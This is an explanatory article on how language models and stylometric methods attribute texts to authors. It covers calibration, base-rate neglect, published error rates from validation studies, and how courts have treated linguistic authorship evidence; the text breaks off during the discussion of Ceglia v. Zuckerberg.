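# Calibration and base-rate neglect when language models guess who someone is

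## What makes a good guess about who someone is?

Attribution means naming the person who wrote a text or who appears in an image. Literary historians attempt it with anonymous books, and investigators use it to try to link online accounts to one another. Many of them use stylometry, which compares the style of texts statistically by vocabulary, syntax, punctuation and sequences of characters. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can now attempt attribution too. When a user pastes in a passage and asks who wrote it, they often answer with a name.

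In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper tested whether models could identify her from her unpublished writing. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named her as the author of every 150-word snippet, and that a Semafor journalist got the same result with a segment of his own 2019 book. Other models did less well. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper writes that ChatGPT falsely attributed part of a fantasy novel she was writing to K.J. Parker, an established fantasy novelist. She adds that the models often gave nonsensical reasons even when they named the right person. Someone who did not already know the author would have found little in the answers to distinguish correct guesses from wrong ones.

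### Naming with a list and without one

The difficulty of the task depends heavily on what the guesser knows about the possible authors. In a closed set, the guesser has a list of candidates with samples of each one's writing, and the true author is certain to be on the list. In an open set, the true author may not be on the list.

*One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that scores each candidate by how much a sample of that person's writing helps a language model predict the unsigned text. In a closed set, the method only has to rank the candidates and pick the one with the highest score. In an open set, some candidate will still have the highest score even if nobody on the list wrote the text, so the method also needs a threshold below which it names no one. Raw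 scores vary with a text's length, topic and genre, so the researchers rescale them for each text before applying a single threshold to all texts.

A classifier that does well when the true author is always on the candidate list can do poorly when the author may be missing from it. *Open Set Authorship Attribution toward Demystifying Victorian Periodicals* (Badirli, Borgo Ton and colleagues, 2019) reports nearly perfect accuracy from a simple classifier on a closed set of Victorian authors, but concludes that an open set with many candidates calls for more robust methods. Open-set tests deliberately include texts by authors who are not on the list. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) used 200 test authors, putting 100 on the list with three documents each and leaving the other 100 off. The only correct response to a text by an unlisted author is to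 name nobody.

A model abstains when it gives no name, whether because the evidence is weak or because it refuses to answer at all. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) describes systems that abstain when their confidence is low and others trained to answer "none of the alternatives". It also describes verification, in which a system gives a yes-or-no answer about one person at a time instead of choosing among several. Verification suits cases where the investigator knows only some of the possible authors.

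Piper's chatbots had no list of candidates. This is open-world naming, which Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested on a large scale in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They gave each model a single text, with no web access, candidates or writing samples, and asked for a name and a confidence between 0 and 1. The possible authors then include people the model has never encountered and so cannot name. The prompt also told the models to give their best answer even when unsure, which discourages abstention on the texts where it would be most useful.

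### Counting the hits

Suppose a system is given 100 unsigned texts, names an author for 40 of them and is right 30 times. Its precision, the share of its answers that are right, is 75%. Its recall, the share of all texts for which it names the right author, is 30%. If it had to answer every time, it might name the right author for five of the remaining 60 texts. Recall would rise to 35%, precision would fall to 35%, and the number of wrong answers would rise from 10 to 65.

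A single "accuracy" figure can mean either precision or recall. Desai and colleagues calculate accuracy only over the texts that a model answered, so their figure is precision. Recall would be close to it because the models seldom refused. Precision matters more to a person at risk of a false attribution, while someone hoping to stay anonymous has more reason to look at recall.

A system is well calibrated if the names it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and those it gives with 10% confidence are right about 10% of the time. Desai and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on texts published after the models' training data ended. It reported an average confidence of 17% and was right 27% of the time, so its confidence was too low on average. A system that is right 27% of the time and reports 27% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its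 confidence doesn't help anyone tell the right names from the wrong ones. Researchers have scores that penalise both poor calibration and this failure to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Bayes' rule and the famous columnist

What confidence should a guesser have? The answer comes from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 75% is the same as odds of 3 to 1. The prior odds describe the situation before anyone examines the text, and they rest on the base rate: how often texts of this kind come from this person. The likelihood ratio describes the text itself. It is the number of times more probable such a text is if the candidate wrote it than if someone else did. The rule multiplies the two:

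posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose any of 10,000 people could have written an unsigned opinion piece. One of them is a famous columnist, and the piece fits the columnist 50 times better than it fits anyone else. If all 10,000 were equally likely authors beforehand, the prior odds on the columnist are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by 50 gives 50 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.5%. The resemblance has raised the columnist's chances about fiftyfold from 0.01%, but the author is still far more likely to be one of the other 9,999 people.

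Now suppose the columnist writes 100 times as many such pieces as each of the others. The prior odds become 100 to 9,999. The wording of the piece hasn't changed, so the likelihood ratio is still 50, which makes the posterior odds 5,000 to 9,999 and the probability about 33%.

| Possible authors | Columnist's output compared with each other person's | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Probability that the columnist wrote it |
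|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | equal | 50 | 50 to 9 | 85% |
| 10,000 | equal | 50 | 50 to 9,999 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 100 times as much | 50 | 5,000 to 9,999 | 33% |

The row with ten candidates shows why a high score in a small closed set is a poor guide to open-world naming. Evidence that is nearly conclusive among ten people is almost worthless among ten thousand. With equal priors in the larger pool, the text would have to fit the columnist 9,999 times better than it fit each of the others for the columnist to have a 50% chance of being the author.

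A guesser who ignores the pool makes a large error here by reading odds of 50 to 1 as a probability of 98%. Lawyers call a version of this error the prosecutor's fallacy.

The example also supports naming prolific people. When the columnist writes 100 times as much as each of the others, the columnist is 5,000 times as likely to be the author as any other individual in the pool. Anyone forced to give one name should therefore name the columnist. They would be wrong two times in three, and every wrong guess would name the same well-known person. A run of false attributions to a celebrity is thus weak evidence of bad reasoning, because the guesser may have reasoned well but had no chance to abstain.

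The columnist has the higher prior because of how much they have written, though, and fame is only a rough proxy for that. A novelist with millions of readers may never have written a restaurant review, and in that case their fame should not raise the probability that they wrote an unsigned one.

### What people do with base rates

In the best-known study of whether people reason this way, *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five descriptions, supposedly picked at random, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer.

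The design works without anyone knowing how strongly a description suggests an engineer, because both groups read the same words and the likelihood ratio cancels out when their answers are compared. The odds the two groups give should therefore differ only by the ratio of the prior odds, 70/30 divided by 30/70, or 5.44. If people answer 50% when engineers are the minority, they should answer about 84% for the same description when engineers are the majority. The actual averages were 50% and 55%.

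People used the base rate correctly when they knew nothing about a man, but dropped it when they were given a useless description of him. With no description, they gave the correct answers, 30% in one group and 70% in the other. Kahneman and Tversky also asked about "Dick", a married man of 30, able, motivated and well liked by his colleagues. They had written this description to carry no information about his profession, so the correct answers were still 30% and 70%, but the median answer was 50% in both groups.

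Another experiment in the same article is closer to attribution because participants chose among listed categories. They read a sketch of "Tom W.", an orderly and unsociable student with a taste for science fiction, and ranked nine fields of graduate study by how likely he was to be in each. Their rankings almost exactly matched other people's ratings of how much Tom resembled a typical student in each field (correlation 0.97), but correlated negatively with the fields' estimated sizes (−0.65). More than 95% thought he was more likely to study computer science than the humanities or education, although the humanities and education had about three times as many students by the same estimates. The participants also had little faith in the personality tests behind the sketch. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people predict by resemblance, which they called "representativeness". Judging by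 resemblance while giving too little weight to the base rate is called base-rate neglect.

People make the same error in the cab problem, which has no personality sketch. In a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, a witness to a hit-and-run says that the cab was Green. Tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. Of every 100 such accidents, Green cabs would cause 15, and the witness would call 12 of those Green. Blue cabs would cause the other 85, and the witness would mistakenly call 17 of those Green. So a report of "Green" is right 12 times in 29, or 41% of the time. Bar-Hillel (1977) set this problem in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, and the median answer was 80%. Thirty-six per cent of the participants gave the witness's accuracy as their answer, and only about one in ten came near 41%.

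Bar-Hillel (1980) explains that people rank information by how relevant it seems and let the more relevant item displace the less relevant one. In the cab problem, the witness's report seems more relevant than the make-up of the city's fleet because it is about the particular cab. The explanation predicts that people will use a base rate once it appears to bear on the particular case. Bar-Hillel tested this with a story about two motors, one of which had caused 85% of past breakdowns, and a device that indicated the other was at fault. The arithmetic is the same as in the cab problem, but the base rate now describes the motors themselves. The median answer was 40%. The support is weaker than that figure suggests, because four other stories with the same structure gave medians from 38% to 75%.

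Bar-Hillel cites an earlier finding in which another researcher left the base rates out of a similar problem, and the participants showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Open-world naming closely resembles this case, because someone who pastes a text into a chatbot and asks for a name also leaves out the base rates.

### How general is the effect?

Later researchers disputed how often people neglect base rates, and whether they are always wrong to do so. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, pointed out that a base rate applies only if the case is a random draw from the population it describes. Someone who meets a 50-year-old man at a dean's birthday party should not guess his profession from national employment figures. The researchers also repeated the engineer and lawyer study with 97 students. The higher base rate raised the average answer by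 9.8 points when the experimenters only stated that the descriptions were randomly selected, and by 17.3 points when the students drew a folded description from an urn themselves. Full use of the base rate would have raised it by 27 or 28 points. On a problem about soccer results, where everyday experience already teaches people to combine base rates with details of the case, their answers were indistinguishable from those given by Bayes' rule.

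A passage in a chatbot window is not a random sample of everything in print. It may be the user's own draft or a colleague's email, in which case the columnist's huge share of published opinion pieces is weak evidence of who wrote it. Bayes' rule still applies, but it is hard to know which prior to use.

Koehler (1996) reviewed the literature in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* and argued that people almost always use base rates to some degree. How much they do so depends on the task, and they rely on base rates more when they have learned them from experience or can think of them as frequencies. A 1988 experiment reported in *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context* (2025) supports the claim that the task matters, but offers less support for the claim about frequencies. In the experiment, 48 people solved problems with identical arithmetic and different stories.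 For problems with one piece of evidence, the correct answer averaged 38%. People's answers averaged 38% to 44% when the story was about urns and coloured balls, and 60% to 77% when it was about cabs. Wording the problems in terms of frequencies did not reduce the error.

Averages like these may also describe hardly anyone. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, used a much wider range of problems than earlier studies and modelled each participant separately. They found one cluster of people who ignored the base rate almost completely and another who took almost full account of it. Base-rate neglect is real, but it occurs in some people and on some kinds of problem, so we can't assume that a finding about one way of asking applies to another.

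### Three faults that look alike

When a model confidently attributes a stranger's text to a celebrity, at least three faults could have produced the mistake, and each can occur without the others.

Fame bias is naming well-known people more often than the evidence and base rates warrant. A model with this bias might name a famous columnist even when a text fits an obscure blogger better and the two write equally often. The model would still be perfectly calibrated on such guesses if it gave them 2% confidence and was right 2% of the time.

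A model is poorly calibrated when its stated confidence does not match the share of its names that prove right. It could choose the most probable author every time, famous or obscure, and still claim 90% confidence for names that are right half the time. It could also be underconfident, as Fable 5.2 was.

Base-rate neglect can even lead a model to overlook a famous writer. Suppose a text fits a student twice as well as it fits a famous columnist, but the columnist writes 100 times as many texts of that kind. The columnist is then 50 times as likely to be the author, but a model that judged by resemblance alone would name the student. A model can also neglect base rates and still be well calibrated. If developers adjusted its confidence to match its record on one collection of texts, that confidence would look accurate as long as new texts came from a similar mix of authors. To detect the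 neglect, a tester would have to keep the description the same, change the base rates, and see whether the answer changes, as Kahneman and Tversky did with their descriptions of engineers and lawyers.

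## How often do measured comparisons of writing style name the wrong author?

Researchers have tested stylometry for decades on texts whose authors they knew, so its results are a useful comparison for language models' guesses. The rate at which stylometric methods name the wrong author ranges from almost never to nearly nine times in ten, depending on the test. Most of that variation comes from the number of candidates, the amount of known and unknown text, and whether both are the same kind of text.

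### Counting, scaling and measuring distance

The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace set the pattern for modern stylometry in 1964 with a study of the Federalist Papers, essays from 1787 and 1788 in support of the US Constitution. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison had both claimed to have written the same twelve essays. Mosteller and Wallace ignored the arguments and counted common words. Hamilton used "upon" about three times in every 1,000 words, while Madison hardly used it at all, and the disputed essays matched Madison on this and many similar habits. Words like "upon", called function words, hold sentences together and depend less on the subject than nouns and verbs do. Their use has become nearly standard in the field, according to *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues, 2026).

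Burrows' Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows published in 2002, turns this idea into a short recipe. The analyst picks the most common words in a collection of texts, often a hundred or more, and works out how many times each one occurs per 1,000 words in the unsigned text and in each candidate's known writing. The next step puts all the words on the same scale. For each word, the analyst subtracts the average rate in the collection and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much writers differ in their use of that word:

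z = (rate − average rate) ÷ standard deviation

A z-score of +1 means that a writer uses the word one standard deviation more often than average. Delta is the average gap between the z-scores of the text and those of the candidate, ignoring plus and minus signs:

Delta = (|z₁(text) − z₁(candidate)| + … + |zₙ(text) − zₙ(candidate)|) ÷ n

The candidate with the smallest Delta is the best match. Here is an invented example with three words and two authors, with rates per 1,000 words and z-scores in brackets:

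| Word | Average rate | Standard deviation | Unsigned text | Author A | Author B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 58 (−0.2) | 70 (+1.0) | 55 (−0.5) |
| and | 30 | 5 | 27 (−0.6) | 25 (−1.0) | 35 (+1.0) |
| but | 5 | 1 | 6.5 (+1.5) | 6 (+1.0) | 4 (−1.0) |

The gaps between the text and author A are 1.2, 0.4 and 0.5, which average to a Delta of 0.7. The gaps for author B are 0.3, 1.6 and 2.5, which average to about 1.47, so the method names A. Without scaling, it would have named B, because the raw rates differ by 14.5 in total for A and 13.5 for B. "The" is so common that its differences outweigh those of the other two words. Scaling gives more weight to "but", which the text uses unusually often, at 6.5 times in 1,000 words, and which A uses at a similar rate.

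A Delta of 0.7 is a distance between writing styles, not a probability. It puts A ahead of B, but the analyst can't tell from it how many other people would have come just as close.

### More candidates, less text and a change of subject

Each extra candidate is another person whose writing might resemble the text by accident. Most attribution studies have used 20 candidates or fewer, which keeps this risk low. *The effect of author set size and data size in authorship attribution* found that the number of candidates and the amount of sample text from each strongly affect performance. In tests on tweets, a classifier choosing among 50 authors named the right one 50.7% of the time with 50 sample tweets from each, and 71.2% of the time with 1,000 from each. With 1,000 authors and 200 sample tweets from each, it was right 30.3% of the time. That is about 300 times better than chance, but about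 70% of its answers were still wrong.

The length of the unsigned text matters because many words appear too rarely in a short text for their rates to be measured reliably. In the example, "but" has an average rate of 5 per 1,000 words. A 100-word message will usually contain it once or not at all, which gives a rate of 10 or 0 and a z-score of +5 or −5. A single "but" can therefore outweigh everything else in the comparison. In a 10,000-word text, the word should appear about 50 times, and chance would typically move its rate by only 0.7 per 1,000. Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), in *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*, list short social media posts among the field's open problems, along with texts by several writers, in which one person's habits mask another's.

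Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) ran the largest well-known test in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*. They removed three posts from a blog and had a program guess which of 100,000 blogs the posts came from. Its first guess was correct about 20% of the time, and the right blog was among its top 20 guesses about 35% of the time. When the program answered only if its confidence was high, the share of its answers that were correct rose from 20% to more than 80%, but it gave half as many correct answers.

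The study's reported recall of 50% is a share of the blogs the program would have got right if it always guessed. As a share of all cases, recall was 10%, or 10,000 of the 100,000 authors, according to *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), a blog post about the study.

In that test the hidden posts came from the same blog as the samples, so they probably shared its subjects and tone. When the researchers tried to match one blog to a different blog by the same person, accuracy fell to about 12%. Letting the method abstain raised precision to just over 50% and again halved the number of correct names. The table gives these results per 100 texts.

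| Task | Right names | Wrong names | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same blog, always guessing | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Same blog, answering only when confident | 10 | 2 or 3 | 87 or 88 |
| Different blog, always guessing | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Different blog, answering only when confident | 6 | up to 6 | at least 88 |

Confidence estimation, which according to the post works "really well" from one blog to another, removes most of the wrong names in that setting, but anyone the program still names is only slightly more likely than not to be the author. Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016) had the same difficulty with blogs, tweets and Reddit comments. Methods that did well within one of these did worse when the known and unknown texts came from different ones.

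### When the true author may be missing

Narayanan and colleagues' program always had the right blog in its collection. In the Delta example, the text could instead be the work of another author, C, who uses "the" 57 times, "and" 28 times and "but" 6.2 times per 1,000 words. C's Delta would be 0.2, much lower than A's 0.7. But if the analyst had never heard of C, the method would still name A, with the same score as before. To set a threshold that would prevent this, the analyst must know how low Delta usually is for the wrong people.

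In *Authorship attribution in the wild*, Koppel, Schler and Argamon (2011) tried to attribute short texts to one of up to 10,000 candidates, with no guarantee that the true author was among them. Their program compares the text with every candidate many times, using a different random selection of features each time, and names someone only if that person comes first in a large enough share of the rounds. The true author's writing should resemble the text in many ways, while an accidental match tends to depend on a few features and so disappears in the rounds that leave them out.

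The researchers report high precision even under these conditions and show how it varies with the number of candidates, the amount of known writing, the length of the text and the share of rounds won. In the tests on tweets, with 50 authors and 1,000 samples from each, a "don't know" option also raised accuracy from 71.2% to over 91%, at a recall of 60%.

PAN, a long-running series of competitions in digital text forensics, has accounted for abstention in its scoring. Its organisers publish practice material, then score competing teams' programs on texts the teams have not seen. PAN ran attribution tasks in 2011, 2012, 2018 and 2019. In the 2019 task, some texts were by nobody on the list of candidates, and a program could answer "unknown". The score combined precision and recall, averaged over the listed authors. When a listed author had written the text, a wrong name lowered both recall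 for that author and precision for the person named, while answering "unknown" lowered only recall.

In PAN's verification tasks, a program reads two texts and gives the probability that one person wrote both. An answer of exactly 0.5 counts as leaving the case open. One of the scores, called c@1, gives partial credit for open cases:

c@1 = (right answers + open cases × right answers ÷ all cases) ÷ all cases

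Leaving cases unanswered raises a program's score only if the program can identify the cases that are hard for it. Suppose a program answers all of 100 cases and gets 70 right, for a score of 0.70. If it leaves the 20 hardest unanswered, where it had been guessing and got 10 right, it keeps 60 right answers and gets credit for another 12 (20 × 0.60), so the score rises to 0.72. If it instead leaves 20 easy cases unanswered, 18 of which it had got right, the score drops to about 0.62.

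c@1 penalizes a false match and a missed match equally, although only the false match puts a wrong name on a text. PAN has also used a score called F0.5u, which weighs a false match four times as heavily as a missed one and counts an unanswered case as a miss.

### How often verification goes wrong

Forensic analysts usually have a disputed text and known writing by one suspect, so their task is closer to verification than to searching thousands of blogs. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) tested a method called LambdaG on twelve collections of English texts. The method first hides the subject matter by replacing content words with their part of speech, so "the cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N". It then builds one simple statistical model from the suspect's sentences and others from a mixture of other people's sentences. For each word in the disputed text, it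 measures how much better the suspect's model predicts that word than the other models do, then adds up the results.

Each collection had equal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs. The error rates below are calculated from the study's counts for six of the collections. The last column gives the Cllr, a performance measure for which lower is better.

| Collection | False matches among different-author pairs | Missed matches among same-author pairs | Cllr |
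|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.25 |
| Amazon reviews | 8.1% | 7.8% | 0.30 |
| Enron emails | 6.3% | 12.5% | 0.43 |
| Yelp reviews | 25.4% | 21.7% | 0.73 |
| Newspaper articles | 24.2% | 34.8% | 0.81 |
| Academic papers | 18.6% | 25.0% | 0.89 |

LambdaG had the highest accuracy on seven of the twelve collections, so these are good results for the field. It still declared a match for about a quarter of the different-author pairs of Yelp reviews. The lowest false-match rate in the table was 4.5%. At that rate, a search of 1,000 people that included the author would match about 45 people who didn't write the text, and probably the author as well.

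The accuracy of other methods varied far more from one collection to the next. One method that compares two texts feature by feature came second in PAN's 2020 verification contest. It was right 93.9% of the time on posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, better than LambdaG. On Yelp reviews it was right 50.8% of the time, no better than chance, and it wrongly matched 61% of the pairs written by different authors.

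### Measuring the strength of evidence

A yes-or-no answer does not show how strong a resemblance is. Many forensic scientists therefore prefer to report a likelihood ratio, in an approach called forensic text comparison. They leave the prior odds, which they cannot know, to the judge or jury.

The usual way to test such a system is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. Testers run the system on pairs of texts with known authors and charge it for each likelihood ratio (LR) it produces:

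Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs]

A system that always reports an LR of 1, meaning that the evidence favours neither side, receives a penalty of 1 for every pair and has a Cllr of 1. It neither informs nor misleads its users. When two people wrote the texts, the penalty is 3.46 for an LR of 10 in favour of a single author and 6.66 for an LR of 100. When one person wrote both, the penalty for an LR of 100 is only 0.014. Strong evidence for the wrong conclusion therefore carries a large penalty, and a system with a Cllr above 1 misleads its users more than it informs them. Scores below 1 are harder to interpret because there is no agreed standard for a good score.

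The Cllr is the sum of two losses, one for failing to separate same-author pairs from different-author pairs and one for ratios that are too large or too small. LambdaG's raw scores have a large loss of the second kind because the method adds up evidence word by word, so a habit that recurs twenty times in a text counts as twenty independent clues. Before correction, its Cllr on academic papers was 18.

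Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, explain that a score of 4, read as a power of ten, would mean the evidence is 10,000 times more probable if the suspect is the author than if someone else is. Many raw scores were above 50, and one exceeded 3,300. Analysts therefore recalibrate the scores on pairs of texts whose authors they know, usually with logistic regression.

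### What recent validation studies found

Barlow and colleagues tested LambdaG on 15 English collections, with texts from 100 to 9,500 tokens (words or punctuation marks) long. With the usual calibration, the Cllr for the twelve collections tested at full length ranged from 0.22 for chat logs to 0.89 for academic papers. The Cllr was much lower with longer texts. On emails from a defunct technology company, it fell below 0.005 in some tests that had at least 3,500 tokens of known writing. On text messages with about 100 tokens of known writing, it stayed above 0.9 under every kind of calibration and exceeded 1 under one of them.

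Some tests on the same company's emails also went above 1. Barlow and colleagues put this down to having only 40 comparisons for calibration. The same method on the same collection could therefore be almost perfect or misleading, depending on how much calibration material the analyst had.

As an alternative, the researchers multiply the raw score by the share of tokens that occur only once in the disputed text, which shrinks the scores of repetitive texts. The method needs no calibration material and did better than logistic regression in about 45% of tests. The researchers cannot yet explain why it works so well and say analysts should still validate it for each case.

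Ghatpande and colleagues tested Japanese blog posts of about 1,000 characters, two from each of 2,287 authors. They combined measures of style, such as pairs of neighbouring characters and the use of commas, with language models' numerical representations of the texts. The best combination had a Cllr of 0.325 and an equal error rate of 9.3%, which is the error rate at the threshold where the rates of false and missed matches are equal. The style measures alone had an equal error rate of 11.8%.

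The study also reports the worst individual errors, which an average hides. For one pair of posts by two different people, the best system produced a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of a single author, higher than the 50 in the famous columnist's case. For one pair by the same person, it favoured different authors by about 250 to 1. The best system based on style alone produced a ratio of about 135 for its worst false match. Combining methods made the worst errors smaller but did not remove them.

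### Why the test must match the case

Forensic scientists broadly agree that validation should reproduce the conditions of the case and use relevant data. In *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison*, Ishihara, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of not meeting these requirements. They took Amazon reviews of 700 to 800 words and imagined a case in which the disputed text was about beauty products and the suspect's known writing was about films and television. For each combination of topics, they compared 1,776 same-author pairs and 1,776 different-author pairs, using the 140 most common words and punctuation marks.

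When the test pairs had the same topic mismatch as the case, the average Cllr (lower is better) was 0.78. It was 0.53 when the pairs combined reviews of kitchen goods with reviews of electronics, which share much of their vocabulary. A court that heard only the second figure would think the method much better than it was on the evidence in the case. Pairs with randomly chosen topics gave 0.64, so testing on a broad mixture of topics also made the method look better than it was for this case.

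In a second experiment, the researchers still tested the system on the beauty and film pairs but set it up and calibrated it on other topics. The system told same-author pairs from different-author pairs about as well as before, but its likelihood ratios were badly wrong in size, an error that a check of ranking alone would have missed. With the kitchen and electronics pairs used for setup and calibration, the loss from poor calibration rose from 0.04 to 0.55. Adding the loss from imperfect separation of the pairs brought the total to about 1.29, which made the system worse than no evidence at all, even though it still carried useful information.

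### Applying an error rate to a new case

An error rate from one of these studies is an average over one collection of texts under one set of conditions. If a new case closely resembles the study's texts and conditions in type of text, length, topic and kind of writer, the rate indicates how often the method errs on such comparisons. A poor result can also rule out a method. For example, Cllr was above 0.9 on text messages with only 100 tokens of known writing, so an analyst in a similar case has good reason to decline to give an opinion.

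The probability that a particular suspect wrote a particular text depends on the prior odds, which the studies set artificially by making half of their pairs same-author pairs. A 9.3% error rate therefore doesn't mean that a named suspect is 90.7% likely to be the author. The rate also can't show whether the real author is someone the investigators never considered, or whether this text is one of the rare ones that produce a ratio of 65 for the wrong person.

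No published test will match a real case exactly, because no two documents are written in identical circumstances. Ishihara and colleagues conclude that analysts will probably have to validate their methods separately for each case, often with texts they collect for the purpose. They also say that nobody has settled which differences matter enough to require separate validation. Grant (2022), in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, likewise argues for validating the procedure an analyst uses to answer the particular question in a case, rather than general approaches or systems.

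Error rates measured on older writing are also a poor guide to emails polished by a chatbot. The Japanese blog posts date from 2008 and 2009, and the Enron emails are older still. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) argues that validation has become more urgent because people can now use chatbots to do part of their writing and mask their own style.

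## What happened when courts and experts relied on writing style to name someone?

Courts and newspapers relied on writing style to name people long before most of these validation studies appeared. The experts in the best-known cases rarely gave an error rate, and other evidence usually did more than style to settle whether they were right.

### What judges ask of an expert

In the United States, a judge decides whether an expert's opinion is reliable enough for a jury to hear. For much of the twentieth century, courts asked only whether the relevant scientific community generally accepted the expert's method, the test from *Frye v. United States* (1923). In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court gave federal judges five considerations, which Selznick (2025) lists in *Forensic Linguistics*: whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other researchers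 have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it.

A judge can still admit an expert whose method has no known error rate. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court held that judges must screen every kind of expertise, scientific or not, but may choose which of the five considerations suit the case. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires that expert testimony help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. A 2023 amendment made clear that the side calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. Some states, including Illinois and New York, still use the Frye test.

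Selznick would apply the full Daubert list to linguists who count features by computer, and the looser Kumho Tire approach to those who read closely for telling habits. That seems too generous to the close readers, who can be wrong as often as a program can. A tester could measure their error rate by giving them texts of known authorship.

Selznick gives the example of the first ransom note in the 1932 kidnapping of Charles Lindbergh's baby, which uses "gut" for "good" and capitalizes "Mony", as a German speaker might. But the writer also spelled "signature" and "indication" correctly while getting "where" and "police" wrong, which could mean the mistakes were deliberate. Selznick thinks linguists hired by opposite sides could reach opposite tentative conclusions. A jury would then need to know how often such conclusions are wrong, which neither linguist could tell them.

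England and Wales have no equivalent of Daubert. Under the common law, judges ask whether the subject lies outside a jury's ordinary experience, whether the witness is qualified, and whether the field is organised and reliable enough to support an opinion. In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed a stricter statutory reliability test for criminal trials. The government declined, but since 2014 practice directions have listed many of the same factors for criminal judges to consider, including whether an expert has properly accounted for a method's margin of uncertainty. An English judge can therefore ask for an error rate, but no statute requires one before an expert can give evidence.

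### Similarities without a name

In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), Judge Bassler, a federal judge in New Jersey, had to decide whether an FBI agent could tell a jury that the defendant had written anonymous threatening letters. The agent, James Fitzgerald, had worked on the Unabomber case but had no degree in linguistics. By the defence's count, he had analysed authorship only ten to twelve times.

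Fitzgerald sorted the documents into known and questioned writings, typed and handwritten, and read all 22 letters. He then colour-coded punctuation and spelling, threats, interesting phrases, and words that people often confuse, such as "there" and "their". Finally, he charted which usages were correct and which were peculiar to the writer. He noted, for example, that the writer left out apostrophes or typed a comma or quotation mark instead. Two other law enforcement officers checked his results, but nobody outside the FBI did.

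The government could not give an error rate or say how much writing an analyst needs before naming an author. It had found one publication on the technique, by the linguist Gerald McMenamin, and Bassler wrote that the court could not tell whether it was "merely self-legitimized". He let Fitzgerald describe similarities between the known and questioned writings and tell the jury how often he had seen each habit before. Bassler barred Fitzgerald from saying who wrote the letters, because an FBI expert's opinion would carry more weight with a jury than the method deserved.

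Fitzgerald had also drawn on the defendant's history and relationship to the women who received the letters, and Bassler excluded this too. Fitzgerald was in effect using the claim that the defendant was an aggressor as evidence that he wrote the letters, but the jury had to decide whether he wrote them before it could decide whether he was an aggressor. In Bayesian terms, Fitzgerald had mixed the prior odds into his reading of the text, so jurors who had already heard about the defendant's past would have counted it twice.

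The ruling is a compromise that leaves the jury with a hard task. Jurors hear that two sets of letters share certain mistakes, along with one agent's impression of how rare those mistakes are. They must then decide for themselves how strongly the combination points to the defendant. If nobody has measured how often the expert gets that last step right, the jurors' accuracy is unmeasured too.

Other courts have set different limits on this testimony. Selznick found eleven reported American decisions since Van Wyk on linguists who identify authors or speakers. An Illinois court let the prosecution's linguist describe similarities but not name an author, and let a second linguist point out differences. A federal court in Florida went further in *Kleiman v. Wright* (2020), a dispute over bitcoin, and let a linguist testify that the questioned and known documents probably had the same author.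 In two California cases, linguists testified that someone had probably *not* written a document. The missed matches in the validation studies show that ruling out an author can also go wrong.

### Ruling out Mark Zuckerberg

*Ceglia v. Zuckerberg* also depended partly on an exclusion. In 2010 Paul Ceglia sued for a large share of Facebook, relying on a contract he said Mark Zuckerberg had signed in 2003. He later produced the text of emails he attributed to Zuckerberg, which he said he had copied into word-processor files at the time. The files lacked the usual technical traces of an email, so it was natural to examine the wording.

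Facebook hired McMenamin, whose work had failed to persuade the judge in Van Wyk. He compared the disputed emails with 35 that Zuckerberg had certainly written, looking at eleven habits such as the use of apostrophes, the spacing of dots in an ellipsis, and the choice between "cannot" and "can not". The two sets differed on nine of the eleven. He concluded that Zuckerberg probably hadn't written the disputed emails. He expressed his confidence in words and gave no error rate.

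Other forensic linguists doubted that a handful of habits in a small set of emails could support that conclusion, as Ben Zimmer reported in the *New York Times* in 2011. People write "can not" one day and "cannot" the next, so a count of eleven habits means little until someone has measured how many typically differ between two batches of one person's email.

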